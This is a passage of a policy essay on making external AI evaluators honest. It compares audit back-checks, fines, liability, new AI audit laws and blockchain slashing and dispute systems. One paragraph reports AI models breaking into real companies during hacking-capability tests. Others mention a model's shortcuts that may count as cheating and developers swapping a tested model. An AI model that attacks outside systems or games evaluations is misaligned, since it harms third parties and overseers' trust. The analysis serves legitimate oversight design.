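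Developers will object to giving secrets to people they didn't choose. The OpenAI dispute shows how seriously they take leaks, and every extra evaluator adds to the risk. A fund could vet evaluators in advance and let developers reject some of them, but this would bring back part of the selection bias. In the earlier example, where the average was 20%, a developer that rejected the two strictest of the five evaluators would get about 17.8% on average from a random draw among the other three. That 2.2-point drop is nearly half the bias of a free choice. Rejections should therefore require a specific security reason that the fund can check.

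Whoever runs the fund might favour the companies that pay for it. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the first money. If contributions are voluntary, an unhappy developer can threaten to leave. A compulsory levy would remove that threat but would require a law, and the government could then put pressure on evaluators. Scholl doubts that any arrangement can keep the facts about AI safety out of politics.

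### Could AI evaluation have back-checks?

Gujarat's back-checks were affordable. The travel and laboratory work for a full audit cost about 26,000 rupees. Repeating a fifth of that work would cost about 12% of the auditor's fee. In the running example for AI, repeating a $90,000 evaluation one time in five would cost an average of $18,000 per evaluation, or 9% of a $200,000 fee. These AI figures are hypothetical, and some evaluations cost far more to repeat, but cost alone doesn't rule out back-checks.

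Reliability is a bigger problem. Honest readings in Gujarat also differed often, because pollution varies from day to day. But auditors and colleges measured the same substances at the same points with the same standard methods, so honest differences should have gone in both directions. The auditors' errors mostly went in one direction, which made the bias visible across many readings. AI evaluators have no such standard methods, and imposing them would, like consensus slashing, discourage the extra effort that can reveal dangerous abilities.

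The other difficulty is access. The colleges in Gujarat could turn up at a plant unannounced, but nobody can test an unreleased model that way because the developer controls the computers it runs on. A back-checker would need the developer's permission, and might have the same reasons as the first evaluator to stay on good terms with the developer. Unannounced tests become possible only after release, and only on the public version.

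Some parts of AI evaluation can be rechecked like a pollution reading. Someone chosen by a third party could rescore a random sample of transcripts under a fixed rule, or rerun an automatically scored benchmark on a preserved copy of the model. Regulators could try a Gujarat-style system on this kind of work first, combining random assignment, central payment and back-checks.

An embedded evaluator's opinion of a developer's safety practices is much harder to back-check, because a second team would need months of similar access and might reasonably disagree. Pooled funding and third-party assignment could still make such an evaluator less dependent on the developer, but the Gujarat experiment only tested them together with back-checks.

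## Fines, lost licences and liability as penalties for false audits

Most professions that check other people's work rely on penalties instead of stakes. A regulator can fine an auditor or take away its licence, and people who lost money because of a bad audit can sue. Auditors don't have to lock up capital beforehand, and there are decades of cases to learn from. But these penalties don't always prevent false reports. Gujarat's pollution auditors could lose their licences for inaccurate reports, yet false readings were common.

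### How legal penalties compare with slashing

| | Slashing, as proposed | Fine | Loss of licence | Lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days or weeks | Often years | Months or years | Often years |
| Size | Up to the stake | Whatever the law or a settlement sets | Future income | The victims' losses, as far as the auditor and its insurer can pay |
| What someone must prove | Whatever the protocol's rules require | A breach of a rule, sometimes only a careless one | Usually a serious breach | Usually a duty, a fault and a resulting loss |
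| Appeal | Rare | To a court | To the regulator, then a court | To a higher court |
| Who gets the money | The challenger, a fund or nobody | Usually the government | Nobody | The victims |

Fines for false audits can be late and small. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced a settlement with FTX's auditor, Prager Metis, in September 2024. Prager Metis's reports had claimed that the audits met professional standards, but according to the SEC they did not. The penalty for the FTX audits was $745,000, which Scholl calls insubstantial. With a 10% chance of exposure, a penalty of that size would deter a false audit only if the auditor stood to gain less than about $83,000 from it, even if exposure also meant giving up the gain.

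Arthur Andersen lost far more, but its $500,000 fine was only a small part of the loss. In March 2002, US prosecutors charged the firm with obstructing justice because its staff had shredded documents about Enron, and clients began to leave. A jury convicted Andersen in June, and by the end of August the firm had stopped auditing public companies. In 2005, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge had let the jury convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong. The reversal meant the fine could be refunded, but it could not bring back Andersen's clients.

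Scholl adds that governments have since chosen not to destroy another large accounting firm, because the market is already so concentrated. Regulators of AI evaluators would probably be just as reluctant, because the field is so small.

Lawsuits can compensate victims, which fines and lost licences usually don't. But lawsuits are slow, and the outcome can depend on the country. The French company PIP secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier that had approved PIP's quality system, said that PIP had deceived it too. In 2017, the European Court of Justice ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the implants, but had to act on evidence that something was wrong. The court left the question of whether patients could claim damages to national law. Germany's highest civil court rejected a patient's claim that year.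 But in 2021, an appeal court in Paris held TÜV Rheinland liable for negligence, more than a decade after France took the implants off the market.

The European court's rule would suit cases where a client secretly swaps the model that an AI evaluator is testing. The evaluator wouldn't have to assume fraud, but it would be at fault if it ignored a warning sign such as a sudden change in the model's behaviour halfway through the test.

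### What inspections of auditors achieve

Penalties deter faulty audits only if somebody looks for the faults. After Enron, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects a sample of each audit firm's work and can discipline the firm.

*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors that the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, could inspect with auditors in countries that kept its inspectors out. All of them audited foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulation. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, but the result is consistent with the idea that a higher chance of being caught deters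 bad audits.

More warnings from auditors are an improvement only if the warnings are correct. In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, DeFond and Lennox (2017) found that auditors issued more adverse opinions about clients' controls after inspectors criticised their work. They issued more of these opinions to clients whose accounts did contain misstatements, which suggests that the increase came from greater care and not only from nervousness.

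Auditors can cheat on inspections too. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the PCAOB, and between 2015 and 2017 senior KPMG staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. They used the lists to review and improve the paperwork for those audits after the firm had issued its opinions. KPMG admitted the facts and in 2019 paid a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on internal training exams. Random back-checks of AI evaluations would have the same weakness if evaluators learned in advance which transcripts would be rescored.

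Brundage and colleagues propose a body to audit AI auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, whose standards the government would approve. The KPMG case suggests that this body would need rules about its own staff, because its inspectors and the evaluators they inspect would come from the same small pool of experts.

### When more liability makes reports less useful

The best-known evidence that penalties can backfire comes from credit ratings. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 made it easier for investors to sue rating agencies and gave the SEC more power to punish them. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compared corporate bond ratings before and after the act, allowing for differences in the issuers' finances.

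If liability had made the agencies more careful, their ratings should have become more accurate. Dimitrov and colleagues found no sign of this. They report three changes:

- Ratings became lower for comparable companies.
- The agencies gave more false warnings, meaning speculative ("junk") ratings for companies that did not default within a year.
- Downgrades became less informative, in the sense that market prices reacted less to them.

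A simple calculation shows how liability could do this. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a probability q that a model is dangerous. A wrong "safe" report would cost it A in damages and lost business, and a wrong "unsafe" report would cost it B. It does better to report "unsafe" when qA > (1 − q)B, which means

q > B/(A + B)

If wrongly reporting "safe" and wrongly reporting "unsafe" each cost the evaluator $1 million, it reports "unsafe" when it thinks danger is more likely than not. If new liability raises the cost of a wrong "safe" report to $9 million, the evaluator reports "unsafe" whenever it puts the probability of danger above 10%. At $99 million, the threshold falls to 1%. The evaluator knows no more about the model than before, but readers now learn much less from an "unsafe" report.

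Dimitrov and colleagues prefer a reputation-based explanation from a model by the economist Stephen Morris. In that model, an honest adviser who fears looking biased shades its advice away from what a biased adviser would say. Critics had accused the agencies of favouring issuers, so a low rating became the safe choice. Under this explanation, the effect should be stronger where an agency has more reputation to protect. Dimitrov and colleagues found stronger effects in industries where Fitch had a small market share. Earlier evidence from Becker and Milbourn suggests that S&P and Moody's guard their reputations most closely in those industries.

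The act's effect is hard to isolate because it applied to every agency at once, leaving no unaffected ratings for comparison, and the economy was recovering from a crisis at the time. Dimitrov and colleagues argue that the business cycle does not explain their results. Their measure can also count a reasonable lower rating as a false warning, because most junk-rated companies don't default within a year. In *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, deHaan (2017) found that corporate ratings performed better after the crisis, while investors came to rely on them less. If so, prices may have reacted less to downgrades because investors had lost faith in the agencies, not because the ratings had become worse.

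Credit rating agencies first responded to Dodd-Frank by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings in a bond's official sales document, because the act exposed them to liability as experts if they were quoted there. Some bonds backed by loans could not legally be sold without the quotation, and the market for them stalled until the SEC announced that it would not enforce the requirement. An AI evaluator facing similar liability could decline to give a conclusion, or qualify it so heavily that nobody could hold the evaluator to it.

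False warnings do less harm than false reassurance if the danger is great enough, so some shift towards "unsafe" conclusions might be welcome in AI evaluation. But developers and regulators would soon discount warnings that evaluators issue mainly to protect themselves. Evaluators would have less reason to issue such warnings if they were liable for failing to follow a stated procedure rather than for reaching a conclusion that turns out to be wrong, because changing "safe" to "unsafe" would not protect them.

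### What the new laws require of evaluators

Lawmakers in California, Illinois and the European Union have written rules for people who audit or evaluate AI. All of these rules cover independence in some detail, but they contain much less about the consequences of a false report.

California's two acts became law on September 9, 2026. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) lets auditors apply to the state's Government Operations Agency to be designated as an "independent verification organization". The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) creates the public registry. From January 2029, anyone who offers or conducts an audit of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with California law must first register.

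Illinois went further and became the first state to require developers to hire auditors, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 2028, large developers of frontier models must each pay a third party to check every year whether they have complied with the state's safety rules. The Illinois General Assembly provides the text of the act, SB 315.

In Europe, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) covers experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate general-purpose models on its behalf.

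| | SB 813 | AB 1405 | SB 315 | EU experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment and ties | Market-rate pay, never tied to results | Reasonable pay; no interest likely to impair independence | Pay never tied to results; no financial interest in either direction | Commission weighs ownership, staff and contracts |
| False statements by the evaluator | The agency must consider them when it decides on suspension or termination | No specific clause | No specific clause | Not a listed reason for dismissal |
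| Loss of status | Suspension or termination | Removal from the registry | No licence to lose | End of the appointment |
| Fine on the evaluator | None named | None named | None named | None named |
| Who can object | Not yet specified | Anyone can report misconduct | No procedure | The developer |

SB 813 comes closest to a rule against false attestations. The agency has until 2028 to write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and these must take account of "material misrepresentations" in audit reports. The act doesn't specify whether the auditor must have known that the statement was false. How the agency settles this matters because a broken task can make a careful evaluator's figure materially wrong.

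AB 1405 requires auditors to sign a statement that they followed the act, disclose gaps in the evidence they saw, and keep the supporting documents for ten years. A fabricated audit would breach several of these duties, though the act has no separate offence of lying about a result. The agency can remove an offender from the registry and refer the case to the state's attorney general. Before removing an auditor, it must give written notice and a reasonable chance to "cure or contest" the removal, so an auditor can correct an honest mistake. Licensed accountants follow their profession's standards instead, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

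The registry's complaint system works like a challenge window with no deadline. Anyone can report misconduct without posting a deposit, and auditors can't punish employees for reporting it. But nobody earns a reward, so the act relies on people who already know about a fault and care enough to report it. The agency may also decline to investigate.

An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final act bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit. An evaluator who hopes to work for the developer afterwards therefore still has a reason to favour it.

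Registration could be expensive too. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year to run an earlier version of the scheme. The final act lets the agency set fees high enough to cover its reasonable costs. If 50 auditors split $5 million equally, each would pay $100,000 a year, though the final scheme may cost less and attract more auditors.

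The Illinois act penalizes developers. A developer can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one if, for example, it skips the audit or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the money goes to a state fund. If a developer stood to gain $50 million from a false statement, a $1 million fine would take 2% of the gain, even if the fine were certain. The act excuses statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. It sets no penalty for an auditor who certifies a false result, but the auditor could still be sued for fraud or negligence under other laws.

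SB 315 also makes an audit hard to check afterwards. A developer can require auditors to work on its premises and can restrict their right to take notes or keep copies. Audit papers that reach the state are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. An auditor accused of carelessness might therefore need the developer's files to defend itself, and an outside challenger would see only a redacted report.

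The European rules give evaluators the strongest access. The European Commission can demand access to everything a developer's employees can see and set a deadline for providing it. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would track the evaluation. This stops the developer from learning how the evaluators test its model, but it also removes server records that could expose a fabricated run.

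A developer can object to an expert's independence or qualifications, but the objection can end the appointment only if the proof is "manifest" and "unequivocal". This stops developers from vetoing strict evaluators. Before the Commission fines a developer, the developer has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually inspect the evidence. Of the procedures in these laws, this is the closest to an appeal against an evaluation result, but only the developer can use it, not someone who thinks the Commission's experts were too lenient.

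### Insurance instead of a stake

The European Commission's *Article 31* requires the bodies that certify high-risk AI systems to carry liability insurance, unless a member state takes on the liability or does the assessment itself. It also bars them from selling consultancy services that could compromise their independence. The rule doesn't cover the experts who evaluate general-purpose models for the Commission.

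Insurance solves the capital problem that makes large stakes impractical, because a small nonprofit pays a premium instead of locking up $18 million. It can also compensate victims. But because the insurer bears the loss, the evaluator has less reason to be careful unless its premium rises after a claim. Insurers generally refuse to cover deliberate fraud, so a fraudulent evaluator would still bear the loss itself. Insurance for honest mistakes would therefore work well alongside slashing for proven fabrication.

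### What counts as an adequate audit

To find an evaluator negligent, a court needs some idea of what a competent one would have done. AB 1405 refers to "widely recognized industry standards", but only where they exist. The European Commission's AI Office has been consulting experts on the qualifications and independence that external evaluators should have. According to Jefferson Public Radio, California's governor asked a group of experts to report in November 2026 on whether to set standards for an adequate audit and whether to require evaluators inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems.

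Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law. Bauer-Kahan worries more about companies that test for show, and thinks strong requirements would prevent this. Both could be right, since a detailed standard rules out empty audits, but a reluctant company can also use it to work out the least it must do.

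The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026 also calls for outside auditors. It is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law, and an auditor who misreports under it faces only penalties that already existed.

### Who answers when a test causes harm?

Evaluators can also cause harm even when their reports are accurate. In 2026, AI models broke into real companies during tests that involved Irregular, a contractor that tests AI systems' hacking abilities. An evaluator could correctly attest that the model in such a test broke into its target. If the evaluator's stake depended on the truth of that report, the evaluator would get the full stake back and the company that the model attacked would get nothing.

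Irregular's involvement doesn't by itself show who was at fault. In this kind of test, one company may supply the model and another may design the task, and either may run the computers and control their internet access. If each company assumes the other has blocked outside connections, each can honestly blame the other, and the attacked company has no contract with either.

The new laws would help only a little. If the break-in met the Illinois definition of a critical safety incident, the developer would have to report it within 72 hours of learning enough to believe it had happened. SB 315 doesn't require the contractor to report it, and it gives the attacked company no right to sue, although that company could still use other laws. AB 1405 probably wouldn't apply, because a test of hacking ability is not an audit of controls for compliance with California law. SB 813 lists cybersecurity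 lapses as a factor in suspending a verifier, but a contractor that never applied for designation could not be suspended.

Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith testing, provided that auditors follow established best practice and no gap in liability results. For tests of hacking ability, the conditions could include checking beforehand that the test is sealed off from the internet. The contract could make one party responsible for the seal and require that party to insure against damage to outsiders. Any outside company attacked during the test would then know whom to ask for compensation, and the insurer would have a reason to inspect the setup beforehand.

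### Should private verifiers hold licences?

Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, proposes a larger role for evaluators. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic have described a similar system. As Scholl summarises the idea, the government sets outcome-based safety standards and licenses private organisations to verify that developers meet them. A developer that chooses to join must get a certificate from a verifier and gains partial protection from lawsuits in return. A verifier that fails to deliver the required outcomes can lose its licence.

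Scholl objects that the developer will choose the quickest and cheapest verifier that meets the minimum standard. A verifier that refuses a certificate loses a client immediately, while the penalty for a bad certificate may come many years later, as it did for the rating agencies. The delay alone weakens the threat. If losing its licence in ten years would cost a verifier $20 million, and it discounts the future at 10% a year, the loss is worth about $7.7 million today. With a 10% chance of exposure, the expected loss falls to about $770,000, and if the regulator revokes the licence in only one in five proven cases, it falls to about $154,000.

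Hadfield and Clark's version would also let a verifier impose meaningful penalties on the developer. Scholl points out that Fathom's version lacks this, so a verifier can only punish a developer by withdrawing its certificate, and the verifier then loses the income. But the power to fine a developer would have little effect if the developer could switch to a more lenient verifier. It would work better if a third party assigned verifiers to developers.

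California has adopted only part of the plan. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source. An earlier version would have created a commission for AI standards and safety, but the final act gives the work to an existing agency. The act doesn't require developers to hire a verifier. Nor does it protect them from lawsuits if they do, because an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. A court can therefore examine the quality of the audit.

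This removes much of the danger that Scholl describes, since a developer gains less from a worthless certificate, but it also removes much of the reason to buy any certificate. Developers might still want a designated verifier to impress customers or insurers, but the market would reward a good audit only if those customers and insurers cared about its quality. Scholl doubts that all of them will, because a buyer who doesn't bear the full cost of an AI accident may prefer a product with fewer restrictions.

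The power to suspend a verifier may be more useful than the power to end its designation. A regulator unwilling to lose one of its few competent verifiers could still bar it from new work for six months. A verifier that does ten evaluations a year at $200,000 each would lose about $1 million in fees. This is too little to deter a large bribe, but a regulator could impose a suspension more readily than a permanent ban, and a verifier that appealed successfully would win before it had lost its whole business.

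## What staking and dispute systems have done on blockchains

Regulators and courts usually take years to punish a false audit. Ethereum has slashed stakes automatically since 2020, often within minutes of the fault. Other blockchain systems deal with faults that are harder to prove, and their records are harder to interpret.

### Ethereum

Ethereum's validators each lock up a deposit, typically 32 ETH, and vote on which blocks of transactions to add to the chain. Validators who are offline or late pay minor penalties. Slashing is reserved for three acts, according to Consensys' *Understanding Slashing in Ethereum Staking*:

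- signing two different blocks for the same slot, a turn of 12 seconds
- voting for two candidates for the same block
- casting a vote that "surrounds" an earlier one and so effectively changes history

Each act leaves signed messages that contradict each other, so anyone who has them can prove the fault.

eth2book's *Slashing* describes how the penalty builds up. The validator loses a small share of its balance at once and must leave the network. About 18 days later it pays a correlated penalty, which depends on how much stake Ethereum slashed in the 18 days before and after the validator's own slashing. eth2book's *Part 2* gives the formula:

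min(B, 3SB/T)

Here B is the validator's balance, S is the total slashed in those 36 days and T is the balance of all validators. If 1% of all stake is at fault, each offender loses 3% of its balance. If a third is at fault, which is enough to finalise two conflicting versions of the chain, each offender loses everything. For an isolated fault, this penalty is close to zero. To make early mistakes cost less, Ethereum's developers started the multiplier at 1, then raised it to 2 and later to 3. Polkadot's *Offenses and Slashes* describes a simpler scale for that blockchain, from 0.01% to 100% of the stake depending on severity.

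Ethereum's formula would work badly for a small group. If 20 AI evaluators had equal stakes, a single offender would hold 5% of the total and lose 15% of its stake. If a registry slashed evaluators for wrong scores, seven who relied on the same broken task would each lose their entire stake.

Slashing has been rare. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) reports that Ethereum had slashed 248 validators by 15 May 2023, 230 for conflicting votes and 18 for conflicting blocks. By February 2024 the total was 414, or about 0.035% of the validators that had ever made a deposit. By September 2025 it was 525, according to data from the analytics firm MigaLabs in a news report that the crypto exchange MEXC republished.

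Consensys says that "as far as we know" operating errors caused all 414 of the slashings up to February 2024. It runs a staking business and has an interest in saying so, but the larger incidents fit its account:

- At Staked, a bug in an attempted efficiency improvement made 75 validators produce conflicting blocks. They lost 18 ETH in total, according to Everstake, another staking company.
- RockLogic ran copies of the same signing keys in two places, and 11 validators lost about 11 ETH.
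- Nearly 100 validators tied to Bitcoin Suisse signed incorrect votes in November 2023 and lost almost $200,000.
- In September 2025, maintenance at the staking provider Ankr and a migration at Allnodes led to 39 slashings, according to Unlock Blockchain. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* counts one more.

These four incidents account for about two-fifths of all slashed validators. Validators in the 2025 incident each lost about 0.3 ETH, roughly 1% of a standard deposit.

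An AI evaluator could make the same kind of mistake. If it reran a crashed evaluation on a backup machine, and both machines signed a score under the same run number, it would have contradicted itself without lying. A 1% penalty on an $18 million stake would be $180,000, or 90% of the $200,000 fee in the running example. Even under an objective rule, the first evaluators to lose money would probably be those with poor record-keeping.

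Faults on Ethereum also come to light quickly, with 81% of those before May 2023 identified within ten slots, or two minutes. Ethereum pays no separate reward to whoever finds the evidence, because the validator who publishes it in a block could copy it and claim the reward. eth2book reports that volunteers have been enough so far, and that in practice only one is needed. Comparing signatures takes little computation, so the verifier's dilemma hardly arises. Checking an AI evaluation means reading long transcripts or repeating the tests, which volunteers are much less likely to do.

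### EigenLayer

EigenLayer, from Eigen Labs, lets people pledge cryptocurrency, including ETH they have already staked on Ethereum, as security for other services. Each service writes its own rules for slashing the operators who do its work. This is closer to AI evaluation than Ethereum's own slashing is, because a service could penalise an operator for a false result. EigenAI's proposed penalty for a wrong model output is an example.

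Slashing became available on EigenLayer on 17 April 2025 to more than 190 services with over 80,000 stakers, according to The Defiant's *EigenLayer Activates Mainnet Slashing on April 17*. But services choose whether to use it. EigenCloud's *Slashing Goes Live on Mainnet* lists LayerZero and a network run by Infura as two launch partners that were adopting it. Another service, mev-commit, decided not to switch it on for its validators at that point. Blockdaemon, which runs operators, expected a gradual roll-out.

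There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an EigenLayer operator losing its stake for a false service result. This is weak evidence that operators are honest, because a small service might slash an operator without attracting attention. Interpreting the absence of cases also requires knowing how many services use slashing and how many results anyone checked.

EigenLayer makes stakers wait only 14 days to withdraw, so a registry with a 30-day challenge window would have to add its own longer lock.

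### Optimistic rollups

Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, three optimistic rollups that use challenge windows, together secured over $30 billion in February 2025, according to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025). Their windows last seven days, partly to prevent an attacker from winning by keeping an honest challenger's moves off the blockchain until time runs out. An AI developer could use the same tactic by delaying a challenger's request for transcripts.

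Upheld challenges against the major rollups appear to be extremely rare, although reliable totals of challenges filed and won are hard to find. One reason for their rarity is that for years few people could cheat. Landis pointed out in 2023 that neither Arbitrum nor Optimism had yet opened the operator's role to outsiders, so the verifier's dilemma had not become a practical problem. The ability to challenge was also limited to a few people. Arbitrum's earlier protocol accepted challenges only from approved validators, according to Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD*. BoLD, its replacement, lets anyone take part.

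Opening the system to everyone also exposes the dispute process to attack. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken*, a 2024 critique, argues that all three known designs for open challenges have weaknesses. Cartesi published the critique and developed one of the designs, so it is partly a rival's assessment. In April 2026 Optimism issued a compulsory update to its challenger software with "important security fixes", according to Optimism's *op-challenger*. If all checkers run the same program, one bug could disable them all, however many of them are honest.

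### What a lack of challenges can mean

Let N be the number of results published, q the share that are false, and v the chance that somebody checks and exposes a false one. If the adjudicator makes no mistakes, the expected number of upheld challenges is

N × q × v

If AI evaluators publish 1,000 reports and nobody successfully challenges any of them, all the reports may be true because the evaluators expected someone to check, or 50 may be false and nobody looked. The number of upheld challenges is zero in both cases because it depends only on the product of q, the share of reports that are false, and v, the chance that someone checks a report.

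To tell these cases apart, somebody has to measure q or v separately. A registry can measure v by planting errors in the evidence. If it plants 60 and checkers find them all, it can be 95% confident that they would catch at least 95% of similar errors. *Looking for Attention* (2025) proposes similar random tests for rollup validators, arguing that dispute rules are useless unless at least one honest validator is watching. A test's result applies only to the kind of error planted, so finding doctored transcripts wouldn't show that checkers could detect a swapped model.

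Random audits of accepted results measure q. If auditors re-examine 300 randomly chosen reports and find none false, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all accepted reports are false. At $90,000 per evaluation, this would cost $27 million. Thirty clean audits would cost $2.7 million but rule out only false-report rates above about 10%. Rescoring existing transcripts would be much cheaper, but it would not detect fabricated transcripts.

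Better tools can also reveal errors that earlier checkers missed. If a new program finds mistakes in dozens of old reports that nobody disputed, those reports went unchallenged because they weren't checked enough.

For rollups, the more plausible explanation is deterrence or a lack of opportunity. Rollups post their transaction data to Ethereum, so anyone can recompute past results, and users would probably be missing money after a successful fraud. A false AI evaluation might leave no comparable evidence for years.

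### UMA and Polymarket

Blockchain applications use UMA to get answers to questions about the real world. Polymarket, where people bet on future events, uses it to decide who won.

UMA accepts a proposed answer unless someone disputes it during a challenge window. The proposer posts a bond, typically $750, and the window lasts from two hours to two days, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). A disputer must post an equal bond. On Polymarket, the first dispute usually restarts the question with a new proposal, and a later dispute can send it to UMA's token holders, who vote by commit-reveal over 48 to 96 hours. Holders with more tokens have more votes, and voters in the minority pay a penalty.

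Disputes are uncommon, but the rate depends on what one counts. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals up to 30 November 2025, or 1%. In 1,403 of them, the question restarted. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports 558 disputed events among 140,582 in October 2025, or 0.4%, though people had traded $972 million on the disputed ones. Polymarket says 0.2% of its contracts go to a vote, according to Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, which carries an analysis by The Wall Street Journal.

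These low rates are better evidence of accuracy than they would be in AI evaluation, because every bet has a losing side with a reason to check the answer, and the evidence is usually public. From September to November 2025, between 99.8% and 99.9% of the first proposals that Nechepurenko could compare matched the final answer. But a wrong answer that nobody disputed would also count as a match.

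*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026. In 54% of them, voters decided it was too early to give an answer. Another 25% ended in "Yes", 19% in "No" and 2% in "Unknown". Most cases that reach a vote are therefore not obvious attempts at fraud, and a challenge system for AI evaluators might likewise mostly handle premature claims and honest errors.

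### When the voters have an interest

In March 2025, Polymarket had a market, with about $7 million in trading, on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. No qualifying agreement existed, according to Liu and colleagues, but somebody proposed "Yes" as the outcome, and a vote upheld it after a challenge. One actor used 25% of the voting power, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test*.

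UMA's penalties did not deter this result, and could even have encouraged it. UMA penalizes voters in the minority, so when a wrong answer wins, it penalizes those who voted for the right one. The P + epsilon attack would use bribes to create a majority for the wrong answer, but someone with a quarter of the votes already has a large part of that majority. A 2025 survey of prediction markets, also titled *SoK*, gives the minerals market as an example of how a large holder can scare others out of voting for the truth by showing its position early.

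UMA's voting power is concentrated. According to the same survey, the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of votes and the 13 largest over 65%, enough to pass a result. The Wall Street Journal found that at least 60% of active voters over the previous year had links to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, or nearly one in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the answer. This doesn't show that those voters changed the outcome. Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, says it has never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints come from traders who lost.

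UMA's designers intended manipulation to cost more than it could earn. Liu and colleagues compared the money in 3,029 disputed markets with voters' stakes at the time. In 24 of them, the possible gain from a wrong result exceeded the stake needed to control the vote. They count all the money in a market as the possible gain, which probably overstates what one manipulator could win. But a manipulator who wins also keeps the stake.

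Liu and colleagues propose adding a review after the vote. Anyone could post a bond to send a result to a trusted reviewer, who could slash the voters behind a wrong answer and use the money to compensate the victims. So far they have only simulated the economics using historical data. If checking a question costs each voter $4, a reward of $480 would attract enough voters in 99% of the markets that their stakes could secure. The reward grows in proportion to the cost of checking, so the equivalent reward for a $90,000 AI evaluation would be about $10.8 million.

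### When the words are the problem

The review that Liu and colleagues propose assumes that a correct answer exists. In 2025, Polymarket asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July, and people traded over $200 million on the answer. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Traders could see what he was wearing but disagreed about whether it was a suit. Both answers drew disputes, and the final vote was "No". Critics accused UMA of subjective and centralised judgement, while its co-founder Hart Lambur denied any manipulation.

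Similar disputes continued in 2026. Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that a market with $345 million in trading depended on whether an interim agreement with Iran met the requirement for a "permanent" peace. Another market was on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. Strategy sold some before the deadline but disclosed the sale a day later. Traders sued after the market resolved to "No". *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) covers a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation.

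Whether a model's shortcut counts as cheating is the same sort of question. A larger stake might make voters think harder about it, but the rules would still lack a definition of cheating.

AI systems might help to settle such disputes, though the evidence is limited. Wen and colleagues gave five language models 259 disputed questions that UMA had already decided, and the best model agreed with UMA 89.6% of the time. The models had web access and were told to use only information from before the decision, but they may still have seen some of the outcomes. A model could also agree with UMA and still be wrong. The researchers also asked models to predict from the rules alone which questions would be disputed, and the best was right only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

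### Changes to the rules

From August 2025, many new Polymarket questions used a "managed" version of UMA's system, which can restrict proposals to approved participants. Challengers disputed 144 of 55,132 proposals (0.3%) under this version, compared with 711 of 27,831 (2.6%) under one earlier version. But the rate was only 0.8% under another earlier version, and the versions handled different questions. Nechepurenko makes no causal claim, because the public record doesn't show when the restriction applied.

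The managed version also relied on few proposers. In November 2025, one address made 45% of the proposals. A registry that admits only vetted AI evaluators might likewise get fewer careless reports but depend on a few organisations.

The people who create Polymarket questions can also clarify the rules after a question opens. Nechepurenko counted 1,549 such clarifications. Of those that could be placed in sequence, 83% came before anyone had proposed an answer. AI evaluators who discover an unexpected shortcut could likewise publish a ruling on it before they calculate the score.

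Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's founder, admitted in March 2026 that its dispute process was "messy" and promised improvements, without giving details.

### Kleros and larger juries

UMA's vote has no appeal to an independent body. Kleros, a blockchain arbitration service, instead draws jurors at random from people who have staked its tokens, and jurors in the minority can lose part of their stake. A party who appeals pays for a larger jury, so a case that starts with three jurors can go to seven and then to 15. *SoK* recommends this general approach for prediction markets, along with secret ballots and jurors chosen for their expertise, because it makes a verdict more expensive to capture.

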